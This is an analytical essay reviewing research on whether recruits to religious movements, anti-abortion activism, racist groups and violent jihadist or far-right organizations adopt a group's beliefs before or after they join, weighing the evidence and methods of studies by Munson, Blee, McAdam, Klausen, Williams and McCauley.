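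Someone could therefore become an initiated member and recruit strangers after agreeing only to try chanting. The movement promised material and physical benefits as well as spiritual ones, and a person could chant for a better job without first accepting any theory of why it should work.

One woman in her early twenties said that she had loved the movement's activities and given them all her spare time, but still felt that something was missing. Then, at a convention in San Diego in 1974, she sat five seats away from the movement's leader, who waved in her direction, and she felt as if she had been "born again". Her practice could hardly have increased, so something else had changed, though it sounds more like devotion to the leader than agreement with a doctrine.

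Other members said that chanting had changed how they saw their past. In the sample of 504 newspaper testimonies, 69 per cent of members reported that they had suffered from spiritual problems, such as a lack of purpose, before they joined. But many members said they had not been aware of any severe problems at the time, so the figure may not show that unhappy people seek out religion. One young man had thought he was "pretty cool" until he had chanted for a while and found that his life was "just a dead thing". A married man had considered himself a saint, but shortly after he began to chant he discovered "what a rotten person I was". Snow and Phillips argued that these members had learned a new way of interpreting their lives and applied it to the years before they joined.

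If so, at least one belief, that life without chanting had been a failure, came after the practice. But giving testimony was part of a member's role. The newspaper was partly meant to attract recruits, and a story about a man who thought his life was fine until he began chanting could appeal to readers who feel the same way about theirs. Snow, a researcher who had converted only in name, also gave testimony when members called on him at meetings. Newcomers heard other people's testimonies at meetings while they were learning to chant, so it is impossible to tell whether the chanting or the stories changed how they saw their past.

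### Practice and study in the Hare Krishna movement

Hare Krishna initiates vow to recite the movement's mantra 1,728 times a day, which can take nearly two hours, and to give up meat, intoxicants, gambling and illicit sex. Yet J. Stillson Judah suggested in a 1974 book on the movement that this commitment could come long before belief. Greil and Rudy, who report his observation, give no figures for how often it did.

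De Backer reached a similar conclusion in *Conversion and Ritualisation* (2016), based on interviews with 40 members, most of them European. They usually entered the movement through ritual, and generally took up its philosophy and theology only after an initial commitment to the practice. Some practices also taught doctrine. People who learned to cook for Krishna heard that food offered to him was free of karma, and so learned the idea that every action has a consequence in this life or a later one.

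De Backer had been a Hare Krishna monk for more than twenty-three years and knew most of the people he interviewed, so they probably told him things they would not have told a stranger. But the movement teaches that chanting purifies the mind and that reasoning contributes little to spiritual knowledge, so members have a doctrinal reason to credit the chanting and play down any arguments that persuaded them.

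One of the cases that De Backer (2017) describes at length in *Religious Experience and Ritualisation* is a poor fit for the pattern of acting as a believer before believing. A Swiss woman called Caroline gives up her law studies in 1998 and travels to India in search of spiritual truth, where she buys two of the movement's books. Back home, she takes one of them, the Bhagavad Gita, to the Zurich temple and asks for someone to explain it. A devotee discusses the book with her and introduces her to chanting, but she doesn't take it up wholeheartedly until later. She is baffled to hear that the self can preach to the mind, since she thinks that she *is* her mind, and she accepts the idea only gradually, after studying the Gita. The order is reversed with dress, since she at first objects to saris and to the clay marks that devotees wear on their foreheads, but adopts both after she moves into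 the temple.

Caroline read and asked questions before she practised seriously, and after that she studied and practised side by side. Her movement first initiated her in 2003, after she passed an exam. Nichiren Shoshu would have initiated her as soon as she agreed to try chanting. A researcher who dated conversion by initiation would therefore find that conversion came before belief in Nichiren Shoshu and well after belief in Caroline's movement.

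### Working to keep a belief

All these studies treat belief as something that a recruit eventually has or lacks. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann questions this, based on her fieldwork among charismatic evangelical Christians in Chicago and the San Francisco South Bay. Luhrmann (2018) reports in *The Faith Frame* that most of them asserted God's reality with firm conviction. She adds that they also said repeatedly that their faith would wither and die unless they went to church every week, read the Bible and prayed, which they never said about their belief that the kitchen table exists.

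They also treated God differently from a table. They said that nothing was impossible for God, but never asked him to write their term papers. One pastor told his congregation to accept a message from God to be calm, but to pray with others before acting on a message to quit their job and move to Los Angeles. Luhrmann concludes that people hold religious beliefs differently from everyday ones and need ritual to keep them vivid. She quotes the anthropologist Pascal Boyer, who wrote that beliefs often seemed "an occasional and elusive consequence of ceremonies" and not their foundation.

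Other scholars dispute that the two kinds of belief differ so deeply. A person can also find it hard to trust God after a bereavement without doubting that God exists. Even so, if committed churchgoers have to renew their faith every week, as her observations suggest, the "murkiness and light" that the UFO study reported in Bo and Peep's camp does not by itself show that the members' conversion was shallow or had failed.

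The evangelicals already believed when Luhrmann met them, so studying them shows more about how people keep a belief than how they acquire one. Her earlier work addressed how people acquire beliefs. In 1983 she moved to London to study modern witches and magicians by reading their books, doing their exercises and seeking initiation. Mayer and Gründer (2010), in *Coming Home or Drifting Away*, explain the idea she developed there, "interpretive drift". Newcomers who practise magic become better at noticing patterns and seeing events as significant. Magical ideas help them make sense of these experiences, and the experiences give content to the ideas. The newcomers gradually move from one way of explaining the world to another.

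Many modern pagans say their belief came first and that finding their religion felt like coming home. During a long search, one young woman wrote down everything she believed, then picked up a book on witchcraft in which "everything fit". In a study of 102 initiated members of Wicca, a modern religion of witchcraft, this sense of recognition scored highest among the types of conversion. But Mayer and Gründer point out that pagan books and websites tell newcomers to expect the feeling, so the score may partly reflect how well people have learned the story. After interviewing German magicians and pagans, they concluded that one person's path could include both coming home and drifting.

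### Practice that never becomes belief

If people can practice indefinitely without believing, practice may have little to do with belief. Luhrmann seems to be an example. According to an anecdote that Mayer and Gründer repeat, London's pagans considered her a gifted and powerful witch, yet she wrote that she had never believed in magic. Some critics argued that if interpretive drift were real, she should have drifted too. But she had not claimed that it was inevitable, and she did feel its pull. *Do Ideas Create Realities?*, The American Conservative's review of her book on the magicians, quotes her as saying that she was "hooked" and that she stood to lose "credibility and career" by adopting their beliefs. Bo and Peep's recruits had the opposite incentive, because they had given up jobs and homes and would have had to admit that this was a mistake if they stopped believing.

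Balch's evidence supports much of the objection. He reports that many members never became true believers, and that some appeared fully committed for months while their doubts remained unresolved. His partner left the group without ever feeling in tune. Practice clearly did not produce belief in everyone. How often it did is unknown, because nobody followed all the recruits from their first day and recorded whose doubts faded. But many of those who were still members when he wrote had been through periods of deep demoralization. They had avoided straying too far from what Bo and Peep prescribed, which kept open the possibility of believing again.

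## Do activists join a movement before they share its views?

The sociologist Ziad Munson found that many activists in the anti-abortion movement had joined first and made up their minds about abortion later. Since most American adults already have some opinion about abortion, one would expect people to join because they oppose it. By contrast, nobody could have believed that Bo and Peep would lead people onto a spaceship before hearing of the pair.

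For *The Making of Pro-Life Activists* (2009), Munson collected the life histories of 82 activists in Boston, Charleston, Oklahoma City and the Minneapolis–St Paul area. In a life history, a person recounts their life at length and the researcher works out the order of events. Munson also interviewed demographically similar people in the same cities who were not active in the movement. Few of the studies of religious converts included such people.

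### From an invitation to a conviction

Daniel Cere, a scholar of religion who reviewed the book for Commonweal, sets out the steps that Munson found:

1. The person reaches a turning point, such as a marriage, a divorce, a first child, a new job, a move, retirement or a death in the family.
2. A friend, relative, colleague or fellow churchgoer who belongs to the movement gets talking to the person, often by chance.
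3. The person goes to a meeting or a protest, or volunteers at a crisis pregnancy centre, which offers pregnant women help and an alternative to abortion. The main attraction is doing something with other people.
4. Among other activists, the person develops definite beliefs about abortion.
5. The person becomes a full participant.

Before the third step, most recruits had only what Munson calls "nebulous" attitudes to abortion. One woman first attended a legislative hearing on the subject because her doctor, whom she trusted, urged her to go. Others went to a rally with a roommate or neighbour and hardly knew what it was about.

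In Our Sunday Visitor's *Meet the Catholic converts leading the pro-life movement*, the campaigner Kristan Hawkins describes a similar start. When she was 15, a woman from her church invited her to be an intern at a pregnancy centre, where she trained as a counsellor and, she says, "actually became pro-life". But a teenager who accepts such an invitation from a fellow churchgoer probably had no strong objections to the centre's work.

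Munson lists so many turning points that most adults must pass through several, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that almost all the activists joined at one. More usefully, he found that people who strongly opposed abortion but were settled in their work, family and church rarely became active. Strong belief was evidently not enough to make someone an activist, though some belief may still have been necessary.

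Activists also came to hold different beliefs depending on the part of the movement they were in. Munson distinguishes four "streams", which seldom mix and often disapprove of each other's methods. People working for changes in the law talk about civil rights. Those who picket clinics see themselves as the last defence of defenceless children. Pregnancy-centre volunteers, by far the largest group, stress the harm that they think abortion does to women. The fourth stream tries to educate the public about fetal development. If most recruits went where a friend took them, they had little opportunity to choose a stream that suited their existing opinions, and they more likely learned their reasons from the people around them.

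### How many had not made up their minds?

The political scientist Jon Shields reports in Christianity Today's *The Accidental Activists* that only 13 per cent of Munson's activists were "self-starters", people whose moral convictions led them to contact an organization on their own initiative. About half had been ambivalent about abortion or even pro-choice before they took part. *Actions > Awareness*, Climate Advocacy Lab's guide for climate campaigners, gives more exact figures, with 23 per cent pro-choice and 20 per cent undecided when they attended their first event.

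Munson's own wording is looser. Lehigh University's *From a social outing to pro-life mobilization* quotes him saying almost one in four had held pro-choice beliefs "at some point in their lives before their mobilization". A woman who supported legal abortion at 19, changed her mind when she had a child at 25 and joined a group at 30 would fit that description, even though her belief came five years before her activism. The 23 per cent and the "almost one in four" are probably the same people. If so, some of them may have changed their minds before their first event.

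Even if the guide's figures are right, 57 per cent of the activists were neither pro-choice nor undecided at their first event, so they presumably already leaned against abortion. Only 13 per cent of all activists had sought the movement out. That leaves roughly 44 per cent who already opposed abortion, at least vaguely, but became active only after they came across somebody in the movement. This group is about as large as the group who formed their opinion later. Knowing an activist helps to explain why its members acted, but not why they opposed abortion.

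These percentages also depend on how well activists remembered their earlier opinions. Still, Munson's result has persuaded scholars who might have been expected to resist it because opponents could use it to belittle activists' convictions. Keith Cassidy, whose research survey *As Through a Glass, Darkly* (2022) is sympathetic to the movement, calls it Munson's most startling finding and judges the book balanced.

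Munson found that religious faith did not always come before activism either. Activists complained that their pastors hardly ever mentioned abortion in sermons, and only one of the 53 members of the National Right to Life Committee was a minister, so the churches were not simply supplying the movement with people they had already convinced. About one activist in five became religious while joining the movement or afterwards. Shields gives the example of Bernard Nathanson, an atheist who had helped found the abortion-rights organization NARAL and who became a Catholic years after he joined the campaign against abortion.

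Activists in the movement pray outside clinics, hold rituals to commemorate aborted children and often regard one another as a religious community. A recruit could therefore pray in public every week before having any settled faith, much as newcomers to Nichiren Shoshu chanted before they accepted its teaching. But the one-in-five figure includes people who found faith at about the same time as they joined. For some of them, the new faith may have led to the activism, since Munson counts a change of religion among the turning points he identifies.

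### What recruits may have believed all along

Cere thinks Munson is only partly right about the first stage of activism. In his view, a first meeting is also "a gentle, but critical, call to conversion", in which members invite a newcomer to see what belonging is like and to identify with the group. He also doubts that first contacts are as accidental as they seem to recruits, because experienced activists deliberately make themselves available to people who might join.

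If Cere is right, activity and persuasion start together. A volunteer who sorts baby clothes at a pregnancy centre also hears people she is beginning to like explain why the centre exists. When she later says she came to oppose abortion there, neither she nor an interviewer can easily tell whether the work or the conversation changed her mind.

Cere also objects to Munson's view that American culture has no deep tradition of opposing abortion and that the movement created its own moral passion. He calls this tendentious because serious reservations about abortion exist in American religious, ethical and medical traditions. Individual recruits may also have held related beliefs before they joined. Moon's followers accepted an unfamiliar doctrine after they made friends in the group, but they had already believed in active spirits for years. Similarly, a woman who says she was undecided about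 abortion may have thought since childhood that a fetus is a baby. Activism might then have led her to draw a conclusion from that belief.

Shields admires Munson's account of recruitment but is less persuaded by his view of the movement's ideology. Munson considers the movement's ideas incoherent because its members combine a concern for civil rights with an emphasis on personal responsibility and the will of God. Shields sees no conflict between these, and points out that the campaigns against slavery and for civil rights easily combined religious fervour with liberal reform. Munson also describes recruits' early attitudes as "underdeveloped, incoherent, and inconsistent". If even committed activists fail his test of coherence, the test may be too strict to show that recruits had no real belief.

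### Women in racist groups

The sociologist Kathleen Blee interviewed 34 women from the Ku Klux Klan, neo-Nazi skinhead groups and Christian Identity, a religious movement that teaches that Jews are descended from Satan. In *Inside Organized Racism* (2002), she reports that a compelling belief, interest or need seldom pushed these women into the movement. Most were educated, and few had grown up poor. Rachel Rinaldo, reviewing the book, reports that most had not been overtly racist before they joined. They came in through people they knew and adopted the ideology afterwards.

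Blee spent years gaining access to these groups. In her lecture *Voyeurism, Ethics, and the Lure of the Extraordinary*, she describes the prize of getting directions to one Klan rally from a leader she had known for many years. Like Munson, she relied on life histories and long interviews, which she used to study both how members had joined and how they saw themselves. *Becoming a Racist* (Blee 1996) examines how women changed their understanding of themselves to fit the movement's agenda and reinterpreted its goals to fit their own lives.

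That finding suggests that belonging changed what the women thought. It also makes their life histories less reliable, because a woman who has come to see herself differently may remember her past differently. Members of these groups regard their doctrine as secrets unknown to the "alien world" outside, and they learn more of it as they prove their commitment. Someone who believes she has learned a hidden truth has a reason to remember herself as ignorant before she joined.

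The secrets are so strange that few women are likely to have believed them before joining. Members "learn" that Jews invented the Holocaust for profit and can make a person ill or cause her to fail a maths test. Blee argues that this belief in an all-powerful conspiracy is more than an extreme form of ordinary prejudice. A woman described as "not overtly racist" could therefore have quietly disliked her black or Jewish neighbours for years and still have acquired the group's doctrine only after joining.

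Much of what members do together is ordinary. At the rally, women carried boxes of hamburger buns to a grill, and a Nazi named Susan complained that she felt trapped at a "Baptist church social". In the 1920s, the Klan offered its members weddings, picnics, baseball leagues and beauty contests. Elderly former members told Blee it had been "just another club" and that "everyone was in the Klan". One woman insisted that nobody had thought of doing anything to the town's only Jewish merchant, then added that "of course, people didn't go to his store".

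These people may have joined for the company and cared little about the Klan's aims, or they may have shared those aims so completely with their neighbours that they never thought of them as beliefs. Decades later, they also had good reason to remember the Klan as a social club. All 34 women in Blee's later interviews were members, so their stories do not show how many others had friends in racist groups but stayed out. Joining such a group is also different from taking up violence.

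### Who went to Mississippi?

The civil rights movement provides good evidence about people who did not join. In the summer of 1964, the Freedom Summer project brought volunteers, many of them white students from the North, to Mississippi to challenge the laws that kept black people from voting. Segregationists murdered three of the project's workers in June. In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam compared the applications of 720 people who went with those of 241 who withdrew.

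Those who went belonged to more organizations, had done more civil rights work, and had more and stronger ties to other participants. In McAdam's model, an intense commitment to the movement's values disposes a person to take part in risky activism, and previous activism and supportive friends then lead the person to act on that commitment.

McAdam's results support the claim that ties help to decide who acts. But nearly all the applicants already shared the cause, so the results are not evidence that belief comes later, or that friendship matters more than belief in general. A student who favoured segregation would not have applied, however many of his friends were going, so the comparison leaves out most of the effect that beliefs could have had.

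Applicants' ties to other volunteers may also have reflected how much they cared about civil rights. A student who felt strongly would probably have joined more groups and met more future volunteers in them. Researchers are unlikely to be able to separate the influence of ties from that of conviction using the applications, since applicants wanted to be accepted and may have exaggerated their commitment.

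The northern volunteers already supported the cause when they applied, but McAdam's later book on the project argues that the summer radicalized them, according to Solidarities' *Radicalizing White Anti-Racists in the Sixties*. They then helped to create a wider upsurge of activism, the book argues. The people who withdrew are a useful but imperfect comparison, because the volunteers had been more active from the start and might have become more radical even if they had stayed at home.

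### Strong opinions in a national survey

Among the general public, people with absolutist views on abortion are more likely to be anti-abortion activists. Eric Swank's *Gender, Religion, and Pro-Life Activism* (2020) found this in answers from 3,860 people in the American National Election Surveys of 2010 to 2012. Seeing little sexism in society, hearing religious conversations about politics and belonging to political groups also predicted activism, but gender, social class and education did not.

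Swank's result is compatible with McAdam's. Americans as a whole disagree about abortion far more than the Freedom Summer applicants disagreed about civil rights, so opinion is much more likely to predict who acts. Swank also found that group membership and political conversation predicted activism, which suggests that ties matter too. But his survey makes it hard to argue that people join the movement through friendship alone and have the same opinions on abortion as everyone else.

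But Swank concludes that absolutist views were among the main things that "drove" activism, and a one-time survey can't establish that. Suppose ten activists all believe that abortion should never be legal. All ten may have believed this before their first protest, or five may have arrived undecided and been won over during the following year. A survey taken after that year would give the same result either way. Munson's account predicts the correlation Swank found as well as the usual account does, because Munson's recruits also end up with firm beliefs.

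A larger survey would measure the correlation more precisely but would not show whether activists joined the movement or adopted its views first. Studies that follow people over time can give better evidence of the order, and so can experiments, such as one on party registration.

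## Do members of violent groups join before they adopt the ideology?

Violent groups hide from outsiders, so researchers can seldom observe recruits before they join, the way Lofland and Stark observed some of Moon's followers. Most researchers start with people the police have already caught or killed and work backwards through court papers, news reports and interviews. Marc Sageman, the psychiatrist who described cliques of friends radicalizing together, used this method in *Understanding Terror Networks*, his 2004 book on 172 people who took part in violent jihad against the West.

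According to McCauley and Moskalenko's *Understanding Political Radicalization* (2017), Sageman searched public sources for family ties and friendships among the 172 people he studied and found that these ties were key to how they had come to terrorism. His work also includes examples of people who joined a militant group through friends or relatives and developed a radical ideology only afterwards.

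Sources like these reveal more about ties than about beliefs. Prosecutors and reporters investigate a terrorist's friends, who may be suspects themselves, but they can rarely establish the month in which he adopted a belief. Schuurman and Carthy (2023), in *Understanding (non)involvement in terrorist violence*, repeat other scholars' warnings that public sources, especially news reports, can be inaccurate or contradictory and may cover some kinds of extremism more fully than others. A sample of participants also leaves out the friends and brothers who did not take part.

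Even a well-documented friendship may not explain how anyone joined. If five friends leave for a training camp together, none of them joined through an existing member, and they may have become friends because they already agreed about politics. McCauley and Moskalenko cite work by the terrorism scholar Mohammed Hafez showing that the great majority of foreign fighters who went to Iraq travelled in small groups. Friends may have persuaded one another to go, or people who were already persuaded may have wanted company on a dangerous journey.

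### Radical opinions and radical acts

McCauley and Moskalenko's two-pyramids model separates what people think from what they do. The opinion pyramid rises from people who don't care about a cause, to those who sympathize with it, to those who think it justifies violence, to those who feel a personal duty to be violent. The action pyramid rises from people who do nothing, to legal activists, to those who act illegally, to terrorists who target civilians. People can skip levels, and someone near the top of one pyramid may be near the bottom of the other.

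McCauley (2020) argues in *The ABC Model* that the opinion and action pyramids should be kept separate because 99 per cent of people with extreme ideas never move to extreme action, and because many people act before they adopt the ideas. Only the second reason is about which comes first, and there is much less evidence for it.

The 99 per cent is consistent with a rough estimate from polls. At least 5 per cent of Muslims in the United States and Britain have told pollsters that suicide bombing of civilians in defence of Islam is often or sometimes justified. McCauley and Moskalenko estimate that this represents about 50,000 adults in each country, and compare it with the perhaps hundreds of people who have taken part in jihadist action. Five hundred people would be 1 per cent of 50,000, and the share of the 50,000 who acted would be smaller if some of those five hundred did not hold the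 opinion.

They compare this with suicide. About 45 per cent of college students report suicidal thoughts, but only 5 per cent ever attempt suicide. The comparison illustrates well how rarely an extreme thought leads to an extreme act. But it gives no reason to think the act comes first, since hardly anyone attempts suicide without having thought about it. Radical opinion could be just as poor a predictor of terrorism and still come before it in every case.

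For the claim that many people act first, McCauley offers no percentage. He lists five reasons for joining a militant group that have little to do with political ideas:

- a personal grievance
- love for somebody who is already a member
- escape from loneliness or other difficulties
- a taste for status and risk
- a slippery slope of growing involvement

These reasons show that people can join for motives other than ideology, but they may also hold the ideology. For example, a man who joins because he loves his brother may well share his brother's politics.

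McCauley and Moskalenko (2026), in *Two-Pyramids Model of Radicalization to Terrorism*, keep the distinction and support it with questionnaires that measure willingness to take part in legal activism separately from willingness to break the law or use violence. The questionnaires are useful for comparing the two, but respondents report what they would do for a group, so the answers cannot show whether anyone who has already been violent held the group's ideas at the time.

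Schuurman and Carthy compared 103 extremists who had planned, prepared or carried out terrorist attacks in Europe and North America with 103 who believed in violence but had done none of these things. Half of the 206 were jihadists and half were on the extreme right. Those involved in attacks were more likely to have access to weapons and to belong to a group or movement committed exclusively to violence. Those not involved were more likely to have self-control, to be raising children, or to belong to a group that also used methods other than violence.

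Schuurman and Carthy selected only people who supported terrorist violence in principle. They began with about 260 people and dropped some who, on closer examination, were not clearly extremist in their ideology. Someone who helped plant a bomb for a friend's sake, without caring about the cause, would not have qualified. Their comparison is therefore strong evidence that belief is not enough to make a person violent, but it can't be used to estimate how many people are violent without holding such beliefs.

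### How most joiners can lack an ideology that matters

Suppose 10,000 of a country's 1,000,000 people hold the ideology of a violent group. One hundred people join the group, and 60 of them do not hold the ideology when they join.

| | Number of people | Number who join | Rate of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the ideology | 10,000 | 40 | 1 in 250 |
| Do not hold it | 990,000 | 60 | 1 in 16,500 |

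In a hypothetical population of one million, 10,000 people hold a violent group's ideology. Forty of them join the group, along with 60 people who don't hold the ideology. A researcher who interviews all 100 members will correctly report that most of them joined without it. Police who watch all 10,000 believers will watch 9,960 people who never join, and will miss 60 of the 100 who do. Yet believers join at about 66 times the rate of everyone else, and are a minority of those who join only because people without the ideology outnumber them 99 to 1.

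Two of the most common observations about terrorists are that most believers never act and that many members joined without believing. Both are compatible with a very strong link between ideology and joining. The link need not be causal, since believers may be more likely to know members and may join because of those ties. To test this, a researcher would have to compare believers and non-believers with equally close ties to the group.

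Joining is about as rare in this example as terrorism in one real estimate. Klausen, Campion and colleagues (2015), in *Toward a Behavioral Model of “Homegrown” Radicalization Trajectories*, assumed about 300 home-grown Muslim terrorists in an American Muslim population of about 3 million, or 1 in 10,000. They concluded that no trait of a population could predict who would become one. They are right that prediction is hopeless, since even among the believers in the example, 249 out of 250 never join. But a trait can still make a large difference to the odds of joining.

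### Violence before ideology

Timothy Williams, who studies why people take part in genocide, argues in *Ideological and Behavioural Radicalisation into Terrorism* (2019) that a person can join a violent group for reasons other than ideology, take part in violence, and adopt the ideology only afterwards. He thinks terrorism researchers have overlooked this order. Many of them accept that people join for friendship or excitement, but still assume that recruits adopt the ideology before they do anything violent. Williams expects most people who take part in violence before adopting the ideology to adopt it eventually, because it justifies what they have done.

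His best evidence comes from genocide. He says only a minority of killers had been radicalized by ideology beforehand. Many obeyed orders, went along with their comrades, feared for their own lives or hoped to loot. One woman in Rwanda killed a man who had once refused to lend her money. In Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge, a boy called Hang was recruited into a children's unit and then given military training. He became a guard outside the walls of a security centre and finally inside it, where he prepared prisoners for interrogation, torture and execution.

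Hang's story shows how far a person can go without choosing a cause, but a terrorist cell in Madrid or New York can't recruit as the Khmer Rouge did. States that commit genocide conscript people, threaten those who refuse, and give soldiers and policemen murderous tasks they did not enlist for. A clandestine cell has much less power over people who have not yet joined. The killers may also have been more ideological than they seemed. Williams himself notes that government propaganda can make many people in a genocidal society hostile to the victims before they do anything.

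Some of Williams's evidence comes from terrorism. Many recruits to the Irish Republican Army (IRA) developed a political outlook only after they had joined and taken part in action such as street riots. Williams cites a study by Rogelio Alonso, who found that many young recruits had no developed political motivation and that the IRA then set about "reinforcing opinions that had hardly been thought through". But the IRA could reinforce only opinions that its recruits already had. A 17-year-old in Belfast could have seen British soldiers as his enemies for years without being able to explain the republican case for a united Ireland.

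According to Williams, the Saudis who trained and fought in Afghanistan in the late 1990s and early 2000s went because of people they knew and out of compassion for fellow Muslims, and had no interest in a global jihad. But those who went because they thought Muslims were under attack already held one of al-Qaeda's main beliefs. Williams also names three men involved in jihadist plots or attacks in Europe who claimed not to be religious. If they told the truth, they are clearer examples of involvement without prior belief.

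Williams calls his article a "plausibility probe", a preliminary study of whether an idea deserves a proper test. He says he could not carry out that test because most published case histories assume that ideology came first and omit the details he would need. The complaint is reasonable, but without those details he cannot show how often terrorists follow the order he proposes. He says it is unclear which order is more common.

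German right-wing extremists differ in whether they describe joining a group or adopting its ideology first. Some, like the women in racist groups whom Blee interviewed, joined for reasons other than ideology. They wanted company and a fight, and the ideas of their *Kameradschaft*, a local far-right brotherhood, didn't matter much to them until later. Others already resented immigrants and looked for people who felt the same. Still others grew up with the ideology at home. One man remembers how his father's eyes lit up when he came home at 13 with a swastika tattooed on his chest. He got both belonging and belief from his father, so it makes little sense to ask which came first.

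### Dating the steps

The political scientist Jytte Klausen tried to determine whether joining or belief came first by dating what terrorists did. *A Behavioral Study of the Radicalization Trajectories* (Klausen 2016) covers 135 Americans who committed jihadist offences after becoming radicalized in the United States. Her team searched court documents, online posts and interviews with families for 24 kinds of behaviour, such as attending a new mosque, growing a beard or training with guns, and recorded the date when anyone first observed each one.

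Two of the most common behaviours were *peer immersion*, which meant finding and spending time with like-minded extremists, and stating a desire to fight abroad or join a plot at home. In 63 of the 135 timelines, or 46.7 per cent, an early sign of radicalization came first, then peer immersion, then the stated desire. The stated desire came before peer immersion in only 12 timelines, or 8.9 per cent. So when Klausen could order the two behaviours after an early sign, peer immersion came first about five times out of six.

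She writes in her summary that peer immersion "nearly always" came before the desire for action. This is too strong, since 42 of the 135 had no recorded peer immersion. The 63 timelines are still the best evidence here that people find extremist friends before they want to be violent. They are poor evidence that people find those friends before they take an interest in the ideology, because the most common early signs were seeking out a new religious authority and looking for jihadist material. The typical offender took an interest in the ideas, then found extremist friends, and then said he wanted to fight.

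Klausen's method made any other order hard to detect. She started each timeline at the first sign of interest in jihadist ideology, so any earlier friendship was outside the period she measured. For example, Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway in 2009, had known his two accomplices, Zarein Ahmedzay and Adis Medunjanin, since high school. But his timeline begins with recordings of two radical preachers that Medunjanin gave him in about September 2006. By November the three were often listening to lectures together.

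Klausen's first 68 cases also suggest that people could start spending time with extremists earlier than the final report implies. In those cases, Klausen and colleagues found peer immersion at the expected stage only about 60 per cent of the time, and otherwise always earlier. In the final report, the figure is 97 per cent. Klausen had added or moved some of the behaviours after a pilot study, so where peer immersion falls in the sequence may depend partly on how the coders defined the stages.

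Klausen also used her cases to test whether people commit terrorist offences without first embracing the religious side of the ideology, and found no evidence that they do. All but 8 of the 135 had converted to Islam, sought religious instruction or authority, changed their way of life or tried to win others over. Little was known about the early lives of those 8. She allows that offenders may have embraced religion and violence at the same time.

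Her test doesn't establish this, because most of what she counted as embracing religion is practice. A man may grow a beard and stop drinking because his new friends have done so. Klausen and colleagues acknowledged that they measured only behaviour, not belief. They assumed that radicalization goes with visible changes linked to the ideology, so their method can't distinguish a recruit who copies his friends without believing anything from a sincere believer.

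Two of the cases show how much the coders had to guess. Mohamed Osman Mohamud had already published four pieces in a jihadist magazine when, in the autumn of 2009, he started university in Oregon, where he drank alcohol and went to campus events. Klausen and colleagues treat his student life as a façade, and his diary is good evidence for this, because in it he reminded himself to show "no signs of extremism". Douglas McCain, the first American to die fighting for the Islamic State, wrote in 2014 that he had become a Muslim ten years earlier. But he kept committing offences that Islam forbids, and he seems to have become serious about the religion only in 2010, when he was spending time with a small group in San Diego, some of whom were radicalized. Klausen concludes that he backdated his conversion to make his past fit his new beliefs.

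She may be right about McCain, in which case he is a good example of someone who associated with extremists first and later claimed his faith was older than it was. But he may have been a sincere convert throughout and still broken the rules of his religion, as Mohamud did. Without a source like Mohamud's diary, it is impossible to tell from McCain's behaviour when he began to believe.

### Recruits who believed first

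Quintan Wiktorowicz's *Radical Islam Rising* (2005) is one of the best-known accounts in which belief comes before dangerous action. In 2002 he studied al-Muhajiroun, a British Muslim group that supported jihad at a time when the attacks of September 2001 had made this risky. As McCauley and Moskalenko summarize it, recruits went through four stages:

1. A personal crisis, discrimination or anger at the treatment of Muslims opened them to new ideas.
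2. They came into contact with activists, who were sometimes friends or relatives and sometimes people they met at the group's study sessions and demonstrations.
3. They accepted the group's leader, Omar Bakri Mohammed, as the one legitimate interpreter of Islam.
4. They came to believe his claim that their salvation depended on supporting jihad, which made the risks of activism worth taking.

McCauley and Moskalenko object that many people believe salvation requires good behaviour and still behave badly. This is a fair reason to doubt that the belief was enough to make anyone act, but recruits may still have needed it before they would take such risks. Williams places joining at the end of Wiktorowicz's sequence, after the recruit has accepted the group's view of the world. In both summaries, recruits have contact with activists before they accept the doctrine, and they accept the doctrine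 before they take up the most demanding practice. Moon's followers typically took these steps in the same order.

Other people adopted the ideology first and then formed their own group. Shelton Bell, a teenager in Florida, converted to Islam after somebody gave him a Qur'an in 2010, and later watched nearly all the online videos of the preacher Anwar al-Awlaki. In May 2012 he began saying he wanted to wage jihad. In June the leaders of his mosque found that he had been gathering its young people to hear about the virtues of jihad, and in July he took some companions out for night-time training. His conviction came before the group, although he was not entirely alone at the start, since the person who gave him the Qur'an later became an accomplice. The teenagers who followed him may have joined the group before they adopted the ideology.

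The internet has made it easier to find an ideology before finding any companions. Of the 80 offenders in Klausen's sample who radicalized before 2010, 17 started online. Of the 55 who radicalized in 2010 or later, 26 started online and 27 through people they knew in person, with no information on the other two. Most of those 26 were converts, and they seem to have found Islam itself online.

Some people who start online are still in contact with other jihadists, however. Emerson Begolly, a young man in Pennsylvania, never met another jihadist in person, but he helped to run an al-Qaeda-affiliated forum and was in touch with several people later convicted of terrorism. Mohamud exchanged more than a hundred emails with the editor of a jihadist magazine between February and August 2009. Klausen doubts that "self-radicalization" is the right word for such cases and suggests "internet-assisted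 co-dependent radicalization". Both men had ties of a kind, but if an email correspondence counts as an affective bond, hardly anyone who uses the internet could be said to have believed before forming one.

Mohamud's first face-to-face accomplices were undercover FBI agents. He met them in July 2010, well over a year after he had started looking for martyrdom videos, and in November he tried to set off a harmless bomb they had supplied. His ideology clearly came before the group, which did not really exist. Without the agents he might never have had the means to attempt an attack, so his case also fits the view that belief seldom leads to action by itself.

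Humam al-Balawi had expressed support for jihad online for months without doing anything violent. Then Jordanian intelligence officers sent him to Pakistan to contact al-Qaeda's leadership, and militants there offered him a bomb vest, which he used to attack a CIA base in Afghanistan. According to McCauley, al-Balawi wrote that he would be ashamed to refuse the vest. He already held the ideology when he met the militants, but his fear of shame suggests that their company helped lead him to act on it.

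People who attack entirely alone are the hardest cases for the view that group membership comes before ideology. Clayton Waagner twice shut down abortion clinics across the United States by sending them letters containing fake anthrax. He had decided to act while holding the body of his stillborn granddaughter and thinking of aborted children. He could not have connected the two unless he already thought of abortion as the killing of children. McCauley and Moskalenko accept that people like him challenge their model, but think they are rare.

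Lone attackers often leave a manifesto that blames a political grievance. Some of these manifestos are self-justification, but it would be inconsistent to dismiss every terrorist who claims a political or religious motive while believing those who deny having one. The three men in Williams's article who denied being religious had their own reasons for saying so. A man accused of helping a jihadist cell may hope that a court will be more lenient if he seems to have had no interest in jihad.

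### Which beliefs come first?

Dividing "the ideology" into separate beliefs resolves part of the disagreement. McCauley (2024), in *The role of ideas in radicalization to terrorism*, complains that researchers define ideology inconsistently and seldom measure it. He prefers to ask three questions from research on social movements: what is wrong and who is to blame, what should be done about it, and who should do it and why. A person can agree with a terrorist on the first question but disagree strongly on the second.

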